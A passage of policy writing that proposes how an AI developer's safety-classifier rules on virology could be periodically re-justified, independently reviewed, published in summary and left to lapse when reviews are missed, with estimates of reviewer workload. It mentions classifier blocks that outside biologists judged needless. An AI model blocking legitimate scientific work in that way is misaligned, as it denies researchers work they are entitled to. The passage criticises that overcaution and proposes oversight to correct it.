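The developer could have to justify afresh any rule that is too dangerous to drop by default. This requirement may not be enough on its own, because American law already requires a fresh finding every year for patent secrecy orders, and agencies still renew nearly all of them. Someone who did not write the rule would have to read the justification and be free to reject it. That reviewer should also see the evidence gathered since the last renewal, including the blocks that outside biologists judged needless.

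The developer could publish the outcome of each review without publishing the rules. For example, it could report that it had renewed 40 virology rules, narrowed six and dropped two, with a general reason for each change. If it reported no changes for four quarters in a row, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it was really reviewing the rules.

A missed deadline also needs a consequence, and the select agent review has none. The rule could stay in force for another 30 days while the reviewer announces publicly that the review is overdue. After that, a rule in the safety margin would lapse. For a rule that covers more dangerous material, the reviewer would take over deciding whether vetted scientists should be exempt.

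Reviewers' time is the main practical limit. If a classifier constitution contained 200 rules and each took a biologist two hours, one full review would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Repeating that every quarter would occupy most of one person's year and would tempt a tired reviewer to approve rules unread. The reviewer could instead spend 100 hours each quarter on 50 rules not yet reviewed that year, and add any that a trigger had flagged. This would cover every rule at least once a year. The developer should not know the order in advance, or it might improve only the rules due for review.
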